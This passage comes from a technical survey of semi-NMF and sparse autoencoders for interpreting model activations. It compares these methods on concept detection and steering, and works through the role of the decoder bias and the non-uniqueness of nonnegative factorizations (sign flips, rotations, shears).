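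‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁, with Z ≥ 0 and atoms of length at most 1,

and they code a new image by minimizing the same objective over its code alone. To interpret an atom, they look at the images with the largest coefficients and at the words that the model's output layer associates with the atom's direction. For "dog", the atoms included ones for black dogs, for long hair and for hot dogs.

They then tested whether the words for an image's most active atom fit the image, using a standard image-text similarity score. For "dog", semi-NMF scored 0.61, random words 0.52 and the true captions 0.78. A crude baseline that uses the activations with the largest norm as atoms scored 0.55, and for "bus" it beat semi-NMF by 0.67 to 0.63. Semi-NMF had a clearer advantage over k-means in the overlap between atoms. Two k-means atoms for "dog" shared 50% of their words on average, compared with 9% for semi-NMF.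 This is probably because every activation in the dataset has a large "dog" component, which appears in every k-means centroid but which semi-NMF can assign to a few atoms. PCA had almost no overlap, but its words fit the images poorly. Parekh and colleagues did not compare semi-NMF with SAEs.

### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues made that comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They factorized the activations inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where each coordinate is one neuron, so an atom is a weighted group of neurons. Multiplying an atom by the block's output matrix gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. For training data, they took 20 concepts from a public database of SAE latents and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 latents with the multiplicative updates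 of Ding and colleagues.

They also added a winner-take-all step to every iteration. It keeps the largest 1% of each atom's entries by absolute value (5% for GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose MLP blocks have 14,336 neurons, each atom can have nonzero entries for at most 143 of them. This step makes the atoms sparse, whereas an SAE makes the codes sparse. The method does not limit how many latents are active on a token.

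The truncated dictionary is no longer the least-squares solution, so the error may increase after an update. The result also depends on the neuron axes, which is reasonable inside an MLP block because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Sparse atoms also rule out some shears. If two atoms each use 143 neurons and share none, subtracting one from the other gives an atom with 286 nonzero entries, which exceeds the limit.

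Sparse atoms also let researchers compare latents neuron by neuron. In GPT-2, the atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the scores the model gives to possible next tokens) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Applying semi-NMF again, this time to the atoms, merges such fine-grained features into broader ones.

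### Detection and steering

The first test measured whether an atom detects the concept it seems to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from its top inputs, then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five that did not. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' averages, so a positive score means the atom is closer to sentences about its concept.

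More than 75% of the semi-NMF atoms had positive scores. Their scores were comparable to or better than those of Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs, and better than those of SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same sentences with the same number of latents. They plot these comparisons but give numbers only for semi-NMF. For Llama, semi-NMF's average score was highest in the first layer, at 2.99, and lowest in the last, at 0.48. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to similarity ratios of about 20 and 1.6. More latents usually raised the scores but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

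The second test measured whether adding an atom to the model's activations steers its text toward the concept. Shafran and colleagues added one atom at seven strengths while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on both expression of the concept and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The comparison included difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

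Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means. The absolute scores were low, however. With 100 latents, the averages for semi-NMF in five layers of Llama were:

| Entries kept per atom | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
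| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The sparsest atoms steered best in every layer. The winner-take-all step may therefore account for part of semi-NMF's lead over SAEs, whose atoms were not forced to be sparse. Shafran and colleagues also call 1% the best setting for detection, but 10% scored higher in four of the six layers they tabulate.

Neither test uses nonnegative codes on new inputs. Detection uses the cosine similarity with an atom, and steering uses only the atom's direction, so the codes affect the results only through the fit and the descriptions. Shafran and colleagues also steered with both d and −d for every method and kept the better result, because some features may suppress a concept. A semi-NMF can add d to a reconstruction but can't subtract it, so nonnegativity gives each atom a sign. The steering scores don't show whether that sign is the one that promotes the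 concept.

### What else differed from the SAEs

The three unsupervised methods in the steering test differ in much more than how they compute codes:

| | Semi-NMF | Matched SAEs | Public SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP neurons | MLP neurons | MLP outputs |
| Training text | 200 generated sentences | The same 200 sentences | Large general corpora |
| Latents tested | All 100 | All 100 | 100 drawn at random from thousands |
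| Atoms | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| Codes | No sparsity constraint | Sparse | Sparse |

The comparison with public SAEs is mainly useful for choosing between available tools. A random latent from a large SAE may represent something narrow or rare, while the latents of a 100-latent semi-NMF fitted to sentences about 20 concepts are likely to represent broad themes in those sentences.

The matched SAEs have the same data, layer and size as the semi-NMF, but SAEs train badly on so little data. For Llama, the encoder alone has about 1.4 million weights, and 200 sentences provide only a few thousand tokens. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs and chose among 2,520 checkpoints, but they report that weak regularization gave dense latents and strong regularization gave many dead ones. The result is good evidence that semi-NMF works better than SAEs on very small datasets. To find out why, one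 would need to test an SAE with sparse atoms, or a semi-NMF with dense atoms and sparse codes.

Using a language model as the judge is a smaller concern, since its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples. The descriptions matter more, because each method's latents have their own descriptions and a vague description is easier to satisfy than a precise one. In later layers, the descriptions come from the tokens that a direction most strongly promotes or suppresses in the model's output, so steering partly tests whether the direction promotes tokens already known to be associated with it. This circularity affects all the methods, so it inflates the scores more than it biases the ranking.

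A later result makes it less likely that nonnegative parts explain the steering lead over public SAEs. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modeled residual-stream activations as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters, each with a centroid and ten directions of variation. In a very similar steering test, they moved activations toward a centroid instead of adding an atom. The centroids beat public SAEs and difference-in-means in most settings, and on Gemma-2-2B they roughly doubled the SAEs' median score. The centroids are initialized with k-means and are not additive parts, so public SAEs may be a weak baseline for this kind of steering. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

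### A larger comparison on vision models

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, compared semi-NMF with seven kinds of SAE at a size typical of SAEs. Their main subject is a different method, which splits individual neurons into parts. All the dictionaries in this comparison had 6,144 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of the vision model DINOv2, and the methods shared the same training data. Some of the results, in percent, are:

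| Method | Judges' preference | Predictability | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 78.1 | 25.7 | 57.2 | 77.3 |
| TopK SAE | 47.4 | 26.7 | 88.6 | 81.2 |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 57.0 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 78.1 |

For the first column, three vision-language models were given the nine images that most activated each of two latents and chose the more coherent set. The score is the share of these comparisons in which a method's set was chosen. Predictability is the correlation across all test images between a latent's activation and a prediction based on a single concept. Agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms.

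Semi-NMF won more of the judges' contests than any other method, but the other results are much less favorable. On a second vision model, it won only 46.6% of its contests and ranked below six of the seven SAEs. Another measure on DINOv2 used a separate image model to compare each latent's 30 top images. By that measure, semi-NMF latents were less coherent than the network's original neurons (55.9 against 59.9), while TopK latents were more coherent (61.4).

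TopK was slightly more stable than semi-NMF here, whereas *Archetypal SAE* found semi-NMF far more stable. Both comparisons used the same family of vision models, so the difference must come from training settings, data or dictionary size, and neither ranking holds in general.

The nonnegativity constraint on the codes can't by itself account for the low explained variance, since 769 suitable atoms would be enough for an exact fit. Either the optimization stopped far from the best fit or the implementation constrained the factors further. A closer fit might raise or lower the other scores.

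Bağcı and colleagues also measured running time, but for semi-NMF they timed only the multiplication by D, using placeholder codes. This took 387 milliseconds per batch, slightly less than the 408 for a basic SAE, but it excludes the search for codes that each new image requires. The matching pursuit SAE, which also searches for its codes step by step, took 1,083 milliseconds. Their language-model experiments did not include semi-NMF.

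## The bias and the origin of the codes

The bias b is the origin from which an SAE's codes are measured. Semi-NMF, as Ding and colleagues defined it, has no b and measures them from the zero vector. Laurberg and Hansen (2007), in *On affine non-negative matrix factorization*, added the missing term to NMF. Their model is

X ≈ DZ + b1ᵀ,

where 1ᵀ is a row of n ones, so every column of X receives the same b. D, Z and b all have no negative entries.

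### Parts that never change

Affine NMF is meant to separate what all data points share from the parts that vary. The Swimmer dataset shows that this is difficult without b. It contains 256 pictures of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Every picture can be built from 17 parts that don't overlap, the torso and the 16 limb positions. Laurberg and Hansen gave ordinary and sparse NMF one atom more than affine NMF, so both could have used one atom for the torso alone. Instead, both mixed the torso into all their atoms. Affine NMF with an L1 penalty put the torso in b and found the 16 limb positions.

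An L1 penalty with unit-length atoms favors mixing. If the torso has length 3 and a limb has length 4, the penalty on a picture that contains both is 3 + 4 = 7 with separate atoms and √(3² + 4²) = 5 with a single atom for the pair. The penalty doesn't apply to b, so the torso adds nothing to it when b represents the torso.

A simpler method subtracts the smallest value in each row of X before running NMF. In a synthetic test with ten atoms, this improved on plain NMF but did worse than affine NMF. Noise also distorts these minima. For semi-NMF the method fails even without noise, because atoms with negative entries can push a coordinate below its value in b.

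The decoder bias b of an SAE is the same constant without the sign constraint. Zhu and colleagues point out that b can also be treated as an extra atom whose coefficient is always 1. Unlike other atoms, it is exempt from the sparsity penalty and doesn't count toward k. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) shows that an autoencoder that can recover sparse codes from data without a constant can also recover them when a constant is added. The difficulty comes from having to learn D, Z and b together.

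### Shifting the codes

Let s be any vector with m entries. Adding s to every code and subtracting Ds from b leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

D(Z + s1ᵀ) + (b − Ds)1ᵀ = DZ + b1ᵀ.

Nonnegativity limits only downward shifts of a latent, which can be no larger than its smallest value across the inputs. In affine NMF, the constraint b ≥ 0 also limits upward shifts, but semi-NMF and SAEs have no such limit. In the first worked example, where b = 0 and the first atom is (2, −1), we can add 1 to the first latent on every input and set b = (−2, 1). The fit is still exact, but the latent is now active on all inputs.

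Requiring each latent to be zero on at least one input fixes the shift s. Shifting a latent down would make it negative on that input, and shifting it up would leave it with no zeros. When the atoms are linearly independent, the requirement also fixes b for a given D, because two exact fits with the same atoms can differ only by a shift.

Sparsity selects this solution. Lowering an always-active latent by its smallest value reduces the L1 penalty on every input and the number of active latents on at least one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses this step to assume that every latent in an optimal code is sometimes off. (Without such a condition, codes may be recoverable only up to a constant, as in the theorem on affine autoencoders that Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, prove.)

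In an overcomplete dictionary the atoms are linearly dependent, so the difference between two exact codes can vary from input to input. Requiring each latent to be zero on some input then no longer determines b. Suppose the data are single numbers xᵢ and the atoms are 1 and −1. For any b strictly between the smallest and largest values, the first latent can code the distance above b and the second the distance below it. Every such b gives an exact fit in which each latent is zero on some inputs. The L1 penalty is Σᵢ |xᵢ − b|, which is lowest at the median, while the number of active latents, summed over the data, is lowest when b is the most common value.

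### The point where every feature is absent

If a feature can only be absent or present to a positive degree, its coefficient should be zero when it is absent. The origin should therefore be the point where an activation with no features would lie. The mean activation is generally a different point, because it includes the average contribution of every feature.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.

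| Origin | Coefficient when absent | Coefficient when present | Active latents per input | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the origin is the mean, nonnegative codes need a second latent in the opposite direction to represent −0.1, and that latent is active on 90% of inputs.

Training can correct a bad origin if the codes are good. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that with the codes fixed, the best b is the average of x − Dz. Correct codes and atoms therefore give the correct b. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty moves b slightly toward the mean. In the example, minimizing ½(x − b − z)² + λz with one latent gives b = λ/9 for small λ.

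This reasoning fails if some feature is always present. In the Swimmer pictures, every limb is always in one of its four positions, so no picture shows the torso alone. Affine NMF can still find the torso because its atoms cannot have negative entries. Semi-NMF can also choose other origins. For one limb of length 1, with unit-length atoms, the averages per picture are:

| What b contains besides the torso | Atoms for the limb | Active latents | L1 cost |
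|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The four positions | 1 | 1 |
| One position | Three differences from that position | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| The average of the four positions | Four deviations from the average | 1 | 0.87 |

Counting active latents favors the second row and L1 favors the third, so neither selects the origin a person would choose. Dorrell also proves that, under an L1 penalty, a code with one latent per category cannot be optimal when the atoms are orthogonal and every input belongs to exactly one category. If some inputs belong to no category, the same code satisfies Dorrell's necessary condition for an optimum.

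The first worked example has this problem too, since none of its four activations lacks both atoms. Once b is free, there is a sparser exact factorization than the original:

```
b = [  2 ]     D = [ -3  1 ]     Z = [ 0  1  0  1 ]
    [ -1 ]         [  3  1 ]         [ 0  0  1  1 ]
```

It has four nonzero coefficients, while the original has six. If the data also included two activations at (0, 0), the original would again be the sparsest exact factorization with two atoms, because its codes for those two activations would be empty. Choosing the sparsest factorization can therefore recover the right origin only if features are absent often enough.

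### The geometric median with many features

In the single-feature example, the median was the right origin. The usual generalization to many dimensions is the geometric median, and Dorrell gives an argument for using it as b. With unlimited latents, each activation x can have an atom that points from b to x, which gives a code with L1 norm ‖x − b‖. No combination of unit-length atoms can reach x with a smaller L1 norm. When λ is close to zero, the best b therefore minimizes the sum of these distances, so it is the geometric median. For larger λ, activations within λ of b get the zero code and contribute their squared distance from b instead.

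But each atom in this solution represents a direction in which some activation lies, not a feature, so the best b for it need not be where the features are absent. The geometric median is certain to be that point if at least half of the activations contain no features. With many features this is unlikely, even if each one is rare. Suppose the features are orthogonal and independent, and each equals 1 on 10% of inputs. Every coordinate of the mean is then 0.1, and the geometric median is:

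| Number of features | Inputs with no feature | Each coordinate of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.096 |

As the number of features grows, all activations end up at nearly the same distance from the center. The point that minimizes total distance to the activations is then almost the same as the point that minimizes total squared distance, which is the mean. Taking the median along each feature's own direction would still return 0, but those directions are what the SAE is supposed to find.

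The error is small for rare features. Measured from the mean, a feature present on 0.1% of inputs has a coefficient of −0.001 when absent and 0.999 when present. An opposite latent would represent the negative value as 0.001, which a small threshold can remove. The error is larger for frequent features. The geometric median is therefore a reasonable starting point for b when there are many features, but mainly for reasons unrelated to the features' absence.

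One such reason is that it resists outliers. Simon and colleagues found that the geometric median and the mean agreed closely on 15 of 19 models. On the other four, a few tokens with extremely long activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table gives the percentage of latents that were dead before training, in the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

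| Model | b = 0 | b = mean | b = geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

If outliers distort the mean, subtracting it can give typical activations a large common offset, which is the problem centering was meant to solve.

### How SAEs set and learn the bias

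There is no standard choice of origin. Gao and colleagues start b at the geometric median of a sample of activations and credit the idea to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). *Breaking the Block* (2025) computes this median with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from the mean and repeatedly averages the activations, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. *Gemma Scope* (2024) starts b at zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the training mean from all activations, so that the latents describe variation around the average. The SAEs in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) have no decoder bias, so the latents must reconstruct any constant part of the activations.

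SAEs also differ in whether they subtract b before encoding. Nelson and colleagues write the general model with separate input and output biases. The usual TopK SAE ties the two. *Gemma Scope* ties them during training, then folds the subtraction into the encoder bias. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a setup with separate encoder and decoder biases.

The choice affects whether dead latents can recover, though not what an SAE can represent. Their own weights get no gradient, but if b is tied, learning b changes their pre-activations and may make them positive. When Simon and colleagues froze b, latents whose pre-activations were always negative stayed dead throughout training. An untied decoder bias would not help these latents either, because it doesn't enter their pre-activations.

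Learning b can take a long time. On synthetic data with γ (the length of the mean relative to the spread around it) at most 5, b reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance to the mean after two million steps. On three real models with large means, including AlphaFold3, it had covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps.

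Starting at the center avoids this delay. On synthetic data with γ = 40, it raised the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest atoms from 0.38 to 0.97. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with 8,192 latents captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts when it started at the center and 73 when it started at zero. Centering made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, whose means are small. These experiments are good evidence for starting near the activations when the mean is large, but they don't test whether the center is better than the point where all features are absent.

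### Latents that act as a second bias

While b is still far from the mean, latents can supply the missing constant. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, latents whose encoder weights pointed toward the mean were active on every input and learned to reconstruct the mean within about 100,000 steps. They learn faster than b because the gradient for their weights, unlike the gradient for b, is proportional to the size of the input. Once they reconstruct the mean, the remaining error changes b very little. With γ = 20, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all other weights were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

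The shift ambiguity arises in practice when zⱼ never falls below some positive value t on the training data. The term t·dⱼ then acts as part of the bias, and one can move it into b by subtracting t from zⱼ, without changing any reconstruction. This shift lowers an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, its only benefit is that the latent may sometimes free one of the k places, which is a weak incentive when k is 64.

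But not every frequently active latent is an offset. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but that something could still be an offset, because removing a subspace also removes any constant part within it.

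Sun and colleagues' other results are better evidence against an offset. Some dense latents vary with a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which a constant cannot do. They also replaced the activation's component along certain dense atoms with the corresponding value from b, which removes only the variation along that direction. This changed the model's uncertainty about the next token, for some atoms much more than for randomly chosen latents. Many dense latents are also off on at least half of all tokens, so their smallest value is zero and no part of them can move into b. Most of the densest latents form antipodal pairs, as expected if they code variation on both sides of the origin.

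## What nonnegativity alone rules out

Fixing the origin does not determine how the latents divide up an activation. To see the effect of Z ≥ 0, suppose we know b and have subtracted it, the fit X = DZ is exact, and the dictionary is complete, so its m atoms are linearly independent. Suppose also that no row of Z is a linear combination of the others.

### The matrix between two factorizations

Let X = D′Z′ be another exact factorization with m latents. X has rank m, so the columns of D and the columns of D′ are two bases of the same space, and D = D′Q for some invertible m-by-m matrix Q. Substituting this into D′Z′ = DZ gives

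D′ = DQ⁻¹ and Z′ = QZ.

Conversely, any invertible Q gives an exact factorization, since (DQ⁻¹)(QZ) = DZ. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) begins its uniqueness proof with this step. Semi-NMF puts no condition on DQ⁻¹, so the competing factorizations correspond exactly to the invertible matrices Q for which QZ is nonnegative.

Each row of Q defines one new latent as a weighted sum of the old ones. The table shows the result of applying five choices of Q to the codes from the first worked example.

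| Change | Rows of Q | New codes of the four activations | Nonnegative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) | yes |
| Swap | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) | yes |
| Sign flip of latent 2 | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, 0), (0, −1), (2, −1), (1, −2) | no |
| Rotation by 37 degrees | (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8), (1, 2), (−0.4, 2.2) | no |
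| Shear | (1, 0.5), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0.5, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) | yes |

Permutations and positive scalings pass for any Z, which is why the definition of uniqueness ignores them.

### Sign flips

Nonnegativity rules out flipping the sign of any latent that is active on at least one input, because the flipped latent would be negative there. This matters most for criteria that treat a latent and its negative alike, such as an L1 penalty on signed codes. Even if such a criterion removes every other ambiguity, it leaves 2ᵐ·m! ways to order m latents and choose their signs. Nonnegativity leaves only the m! orderings, which reduces the count from 48 to 6 for three latents.

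The gain is smaller than the count suggests, because a convention could also fix the signs of a signed factorization without changing the line each latent points along. For instance, the convention could make each latent's largest coefficient in absolute value positive.

### Rotations

A rotation here is any matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, including reflections and permutations. It mixes the latents but preserves the lengths of the codes and the angles between them, so a criterion that depends only on those lengths and angles cannot rule it out.

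If each latent is active alone on some input, nonnegativity rules out every rotation Q except the permutations. On an input where only latent k is active, the new code is a positive multiple of column k of Q, so every column of Q must be nonnegative. The columns are also orthogonal because Q is a rotation, and two nonnegative vectors are orthogonal only if they have no positive entry in the same position. With m columns and m positions, each column has exactly one positive entry, so Q is a permutation.

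If the codes all lie away from the axes, some rotations still keep them nonnegative. For example, if the only codes are (2, 1) and (1, 2), we can rotate them by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction.

With three or more latents, the codes have to spread out, but they don't have to reach the axes. Rotating the codes (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) by 60 degrees about the line through (1, 1, 1) turns them into (1, 4, 1)/3, (4, 1, 1)/3 and (1, 1, 4)/3, which are still nonnegative. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) uses a wider set, the six orderings of (3, 1, 0). The same rotation turns (3, 1, 0) into (5, 8, −1)/3, and for these six codes every other rotation that is not a permutation also produces a negative entry.

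Dorrell and colleagues prove a more general sufficient condition and apply it to pairs of biological neurons, whose firing rates are also nonnegative. When two model neurons responded to well-separated positions along a line, no rotation could mix them without making a rate negative, but a rotation could do so once their preferred positions were close enough together.

A method by Plumbley for separating mixed signals uses nonnegativity specifically to remove rotations. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) explains that the method assumes independent, nonnegative sources but allows a mixing matrix with negative entries, as semi-NMF does. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) states explicitly that each source must also come arbitrarily close to zero with positive probability. The method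 first transforms the data into a rotation of the sources, with each source scaled to unit variance. It then searches for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative, and the result is unique up to order. But the first step relies on the sources being uncorrelated, which already excludes shears. If two latents are uncorrelated and have unit variance, adding ε times one to the other gives them a covariance of ε.

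### Shears always survive

Without such an assumption, we can add any positive multiple ε of latent 2 to latent 1 and correct the second atom:

z₁′ = z₁ + εz₂ and d₂′ = d₂ − εd₁.

The contribution of the two latents is unchanged, because

d₁(z₁ + εz₂) + (d₂ − εd₁)z₂ = d₁z₁ + d₂z₂.

The new latent is a sum of nonnegative numbers, so it is nonnegative whatever the codes are. The new atom may have negative entries, which semi-NMF allows. Since the rows of Z are linearly independent, z₁ + εz₂ is not a rescaled copy of any original latent. Semi-NMF with two or more latents is therefore never unique without a further criterion.

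The table used ε = 0.5, and the first section used ε = 1. With ε = 10, the second atom of the worked example becomes (−21, 12), and the code of the second activation becomes (10, 1), which still gives 10(2, −1) + (−21, 12) = (−1, 2). The angle between the atoms grows from 143 to 177 degrees, so their cone covers almost a half-plane. Nonnegativity requires only that the cone contain the data, and it still does.

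Because the codes in this example include (1, 0) and (0, 1), nonnegativity rules out every rotation that mixes the latents, but it allows every upward shear. More generally, it allows any invertible Q without negative entries, whatever the codes are. Q has m² entries, of which m account for rescaling, and the other m(m − 1) can all vary continuously. With 768 latents, the factorization can therefore change in 589,056 directions without affecting the fit.

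Noise doesn't rule out the shear, because the shear leaves DZ, and therefore the reconstruction error, unchanged. A ReLU encoder doesn't rule it out in this setting either, because if the weights W recover the original codes exactly, the weights QW recover the sheared ones. Holding the atoms at unit length only rescales the sheared latents, so it doesn't rule out the shear.

Even requiring each code to sum to 1 does not determine the atoms uniquely. Vu Thanh and colleagues show this with a family of alternatives that moves all the atoms outward at once, a result they attribute to Gillis and Kumar. With two atoms, one alternative replaces d₁ with 1.5d₁ − 0.5d₂ and d₂ with 1.5d₂ − 0.5d₁. An activation equal to the original d₁ then has the code (0.75, 0.25) instead of (1, 0).

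Some papers nevertheless credit nonnegativity with removing both sign and rotation ambiguities. *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) does so for a model that assigns brain regions to communities, but its uniqueness theorem also requires every community to have a region that belongs to no other. Competing factorizations must meet this requirement too. Otherwise, one could add a multiple of one community's memberships to another's and keep the product unchanged by adjusting the unrestricted matrix of links between communities. This shear gives every region of the first community some membership in the second, so the first no longer has a region of its own.

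### Why NMF can be unique

NMF also requires d₂ − εd₁ to be nonnegative. If some coordinate is positive in d₁ and zero in d₂, any shear with ε > 0 makes that coordinate negative. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) uses this argument to show that an NMF can be unique only if no atom's nonzero coordinates include all those of another atom, and no latent is active on every input where another latent is active.

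For two latents, the condition is also sufficient. It guarantees an input on which only latent 1 is active and another on which only latent 2 is active, so QZ ≥ 0 implies that Q is nonnegative. It also guarantees a coordinate where only d₁ is nonzero and another where only d₂ is nonzero, so DQ⁻¹ ≥ 0 implies that Q⁻¹ is nonnegative. A nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it is a permutation combined with positive scalings. Semi-NMF requires only Q to be nonnegative, so it also allows nonnegative shears, whose inverses have a negative entry.

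One of Gillis and Rajkó's examples shows the difference on a single dataset. Multiplied by four to clear the fractions, its factors are

```
D = [ 0  0  1 ]      Z = [ 2  2  0  0 ]
    [ 1  1  0 ]          [ 2  0  1  3 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]          [ 0  2  3  1 ]
    [ 1  0  1 ]
```

This is the only NMF of DZ with three atoms, up to order and scale, but DZ has infinitely many other semi-NMFs with three atoms. For example, the shear with ε = 0.5 changes the second atom to (0, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and the first latent to (3, 2, 0.5, 1.5). Such shears are also possible in an SAE trained on activations taken directly after a ReLU, because its dictionary can usually have negative entries.

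NMF can also fail to be unique. With three latents, the condition on nonzero entries no longer guarantees uniqueness. Vu Thanh and colleagues give a 6-by-6 matrix that has two different NMFs, even though both factors of the first satisfy the condition. Dense atoms are a more common problem, because subtracting a small enough multiple of one strictly positive atom from another still leaves a positive atom.

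Fu and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic matrices with 200 rows and columns. With five latents, the mean squared error of the recovered latents, each scaled to unit length, was 0.00005 for sparse nonnegative dictionaries and 0.015 for dense ones. The larger error still corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99, probably because random positive atoms have some entries close to zero, which permit only small shears. With a Gaussian dictionary the error rose to 0.75, compared with about 1 for unrelated latents. That result is weaker evidence about uniqueness, because NMF cannot fit data with negative entries.

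### How sparsity penalizes the shear

After the shear, latent 1 is active whenever either of the original latents was, so the number of active latents increases on every input where latent 2 was active without latent 1, however small ε is. In the worked example, this happens only on the second activation. The increase can be large for rare latents. If two latents are each active on 1% of inputs, independently, the shear raises latent 1's frequency to 1.99%, and the average number of active latents in the pair rises by about half.

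If latent 2 is active only when latent 1 is, the shear doesn't change the count, so the count cannot exclude it. TopK is even weaker, since it excludes the shear only if the shear would make some input need more than k latents.

An L1 penalty with unit-length atoms excludes the upward shear in either case. For each unit of the original latent 2, the penalty changes by

ε‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂ − εd₁‖ − ‖d₂‖.

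This is nonnegative by the triangle inequality, and positive whenever the atoms are linearly independent. In the worked example, the shear with ε = 1 raises the total penalty from 17.9 to 34.9.

This makes the original factorization better than its upward shears, but not necessarily than every alternative. If latent 1 is always large enough, we can subtract a multiple of latent 2 from it without making it negative, and doing so may improve sparsity.

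### Excluding an alternative does not make the rest correct

Nonnegativity removes sign flips by assuming that the true codes are nonnegative. If a feature takes both signs, the constraint excludes the true code along with its mirror image. Suppose a feature has the values −2, −1, 1 and 3 along a unit vector d on four inputs, and nothing else varies. The options are:

| Model | b | Codes | Squared error |
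|---|---|---|---|
| Signed code, atom d | 0 | −2, −1, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Atoms d and −d | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3 for d; 2, 1, 0, 0 for −d | 0 |
| Atom d, shifted origin | −2d | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0 |
| Atom d, fixed origin | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 5 |

A nonnegative model therefore has a larger error unless it adds another atom or uses a different origin. In the last row, semi-NMF selects d only because the positive values have the larger sum of squares, so the atom −d would give an error of 10. If the last value were 2 instead of 3, both atoms would give an error of 5, and even the sign would no longer be unique.

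If b can vary, the sign flip is possible again for exact fits too. The atom −d with b = 3d reproduces the same four points with codes 5, 4, 2 and 0. The same is true of any latent with a largest value, because we can replace each coefficient by its distance below that value, reverse the atom and shift b to match. For a latent that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the flipped version is active on 99%, so a sparsity penalty would rule it out. The penalty does much less to distinguish the two signs when a feature is rarely zero.

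Dorrell and colleagues study an autoencoder with nonnegative codes, free biases and a penalty on the squared size of the codes. With one latent per feature, that penalty favors the sign whose values extend less far below the mean. Here it selects d, whose squared codes sum to 35, compared with 45 for −d. The sign depends on the shape of the feature's distribution, so it may not match the direction in which the network uses the feature.

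## Conditions on the codes that make semi-NMF unique

Nonnegative codes never rule out the upward shear, so a uniqueness theorem for semi-NMF needs a further criterion that does. Fu and colleagues use the volume that the atoms span. Suppose again that b is known, the fit is exact and the m atoms are linearly independent. Their criterion is

minimize det(DᵀD) subject to X = DZ, Z ≥ 0 and Z1 = 1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The last constraint makes each latent's coefficients sum to one over the data. The determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the atoms, which for two atoms is the squared area of a parallelogram.

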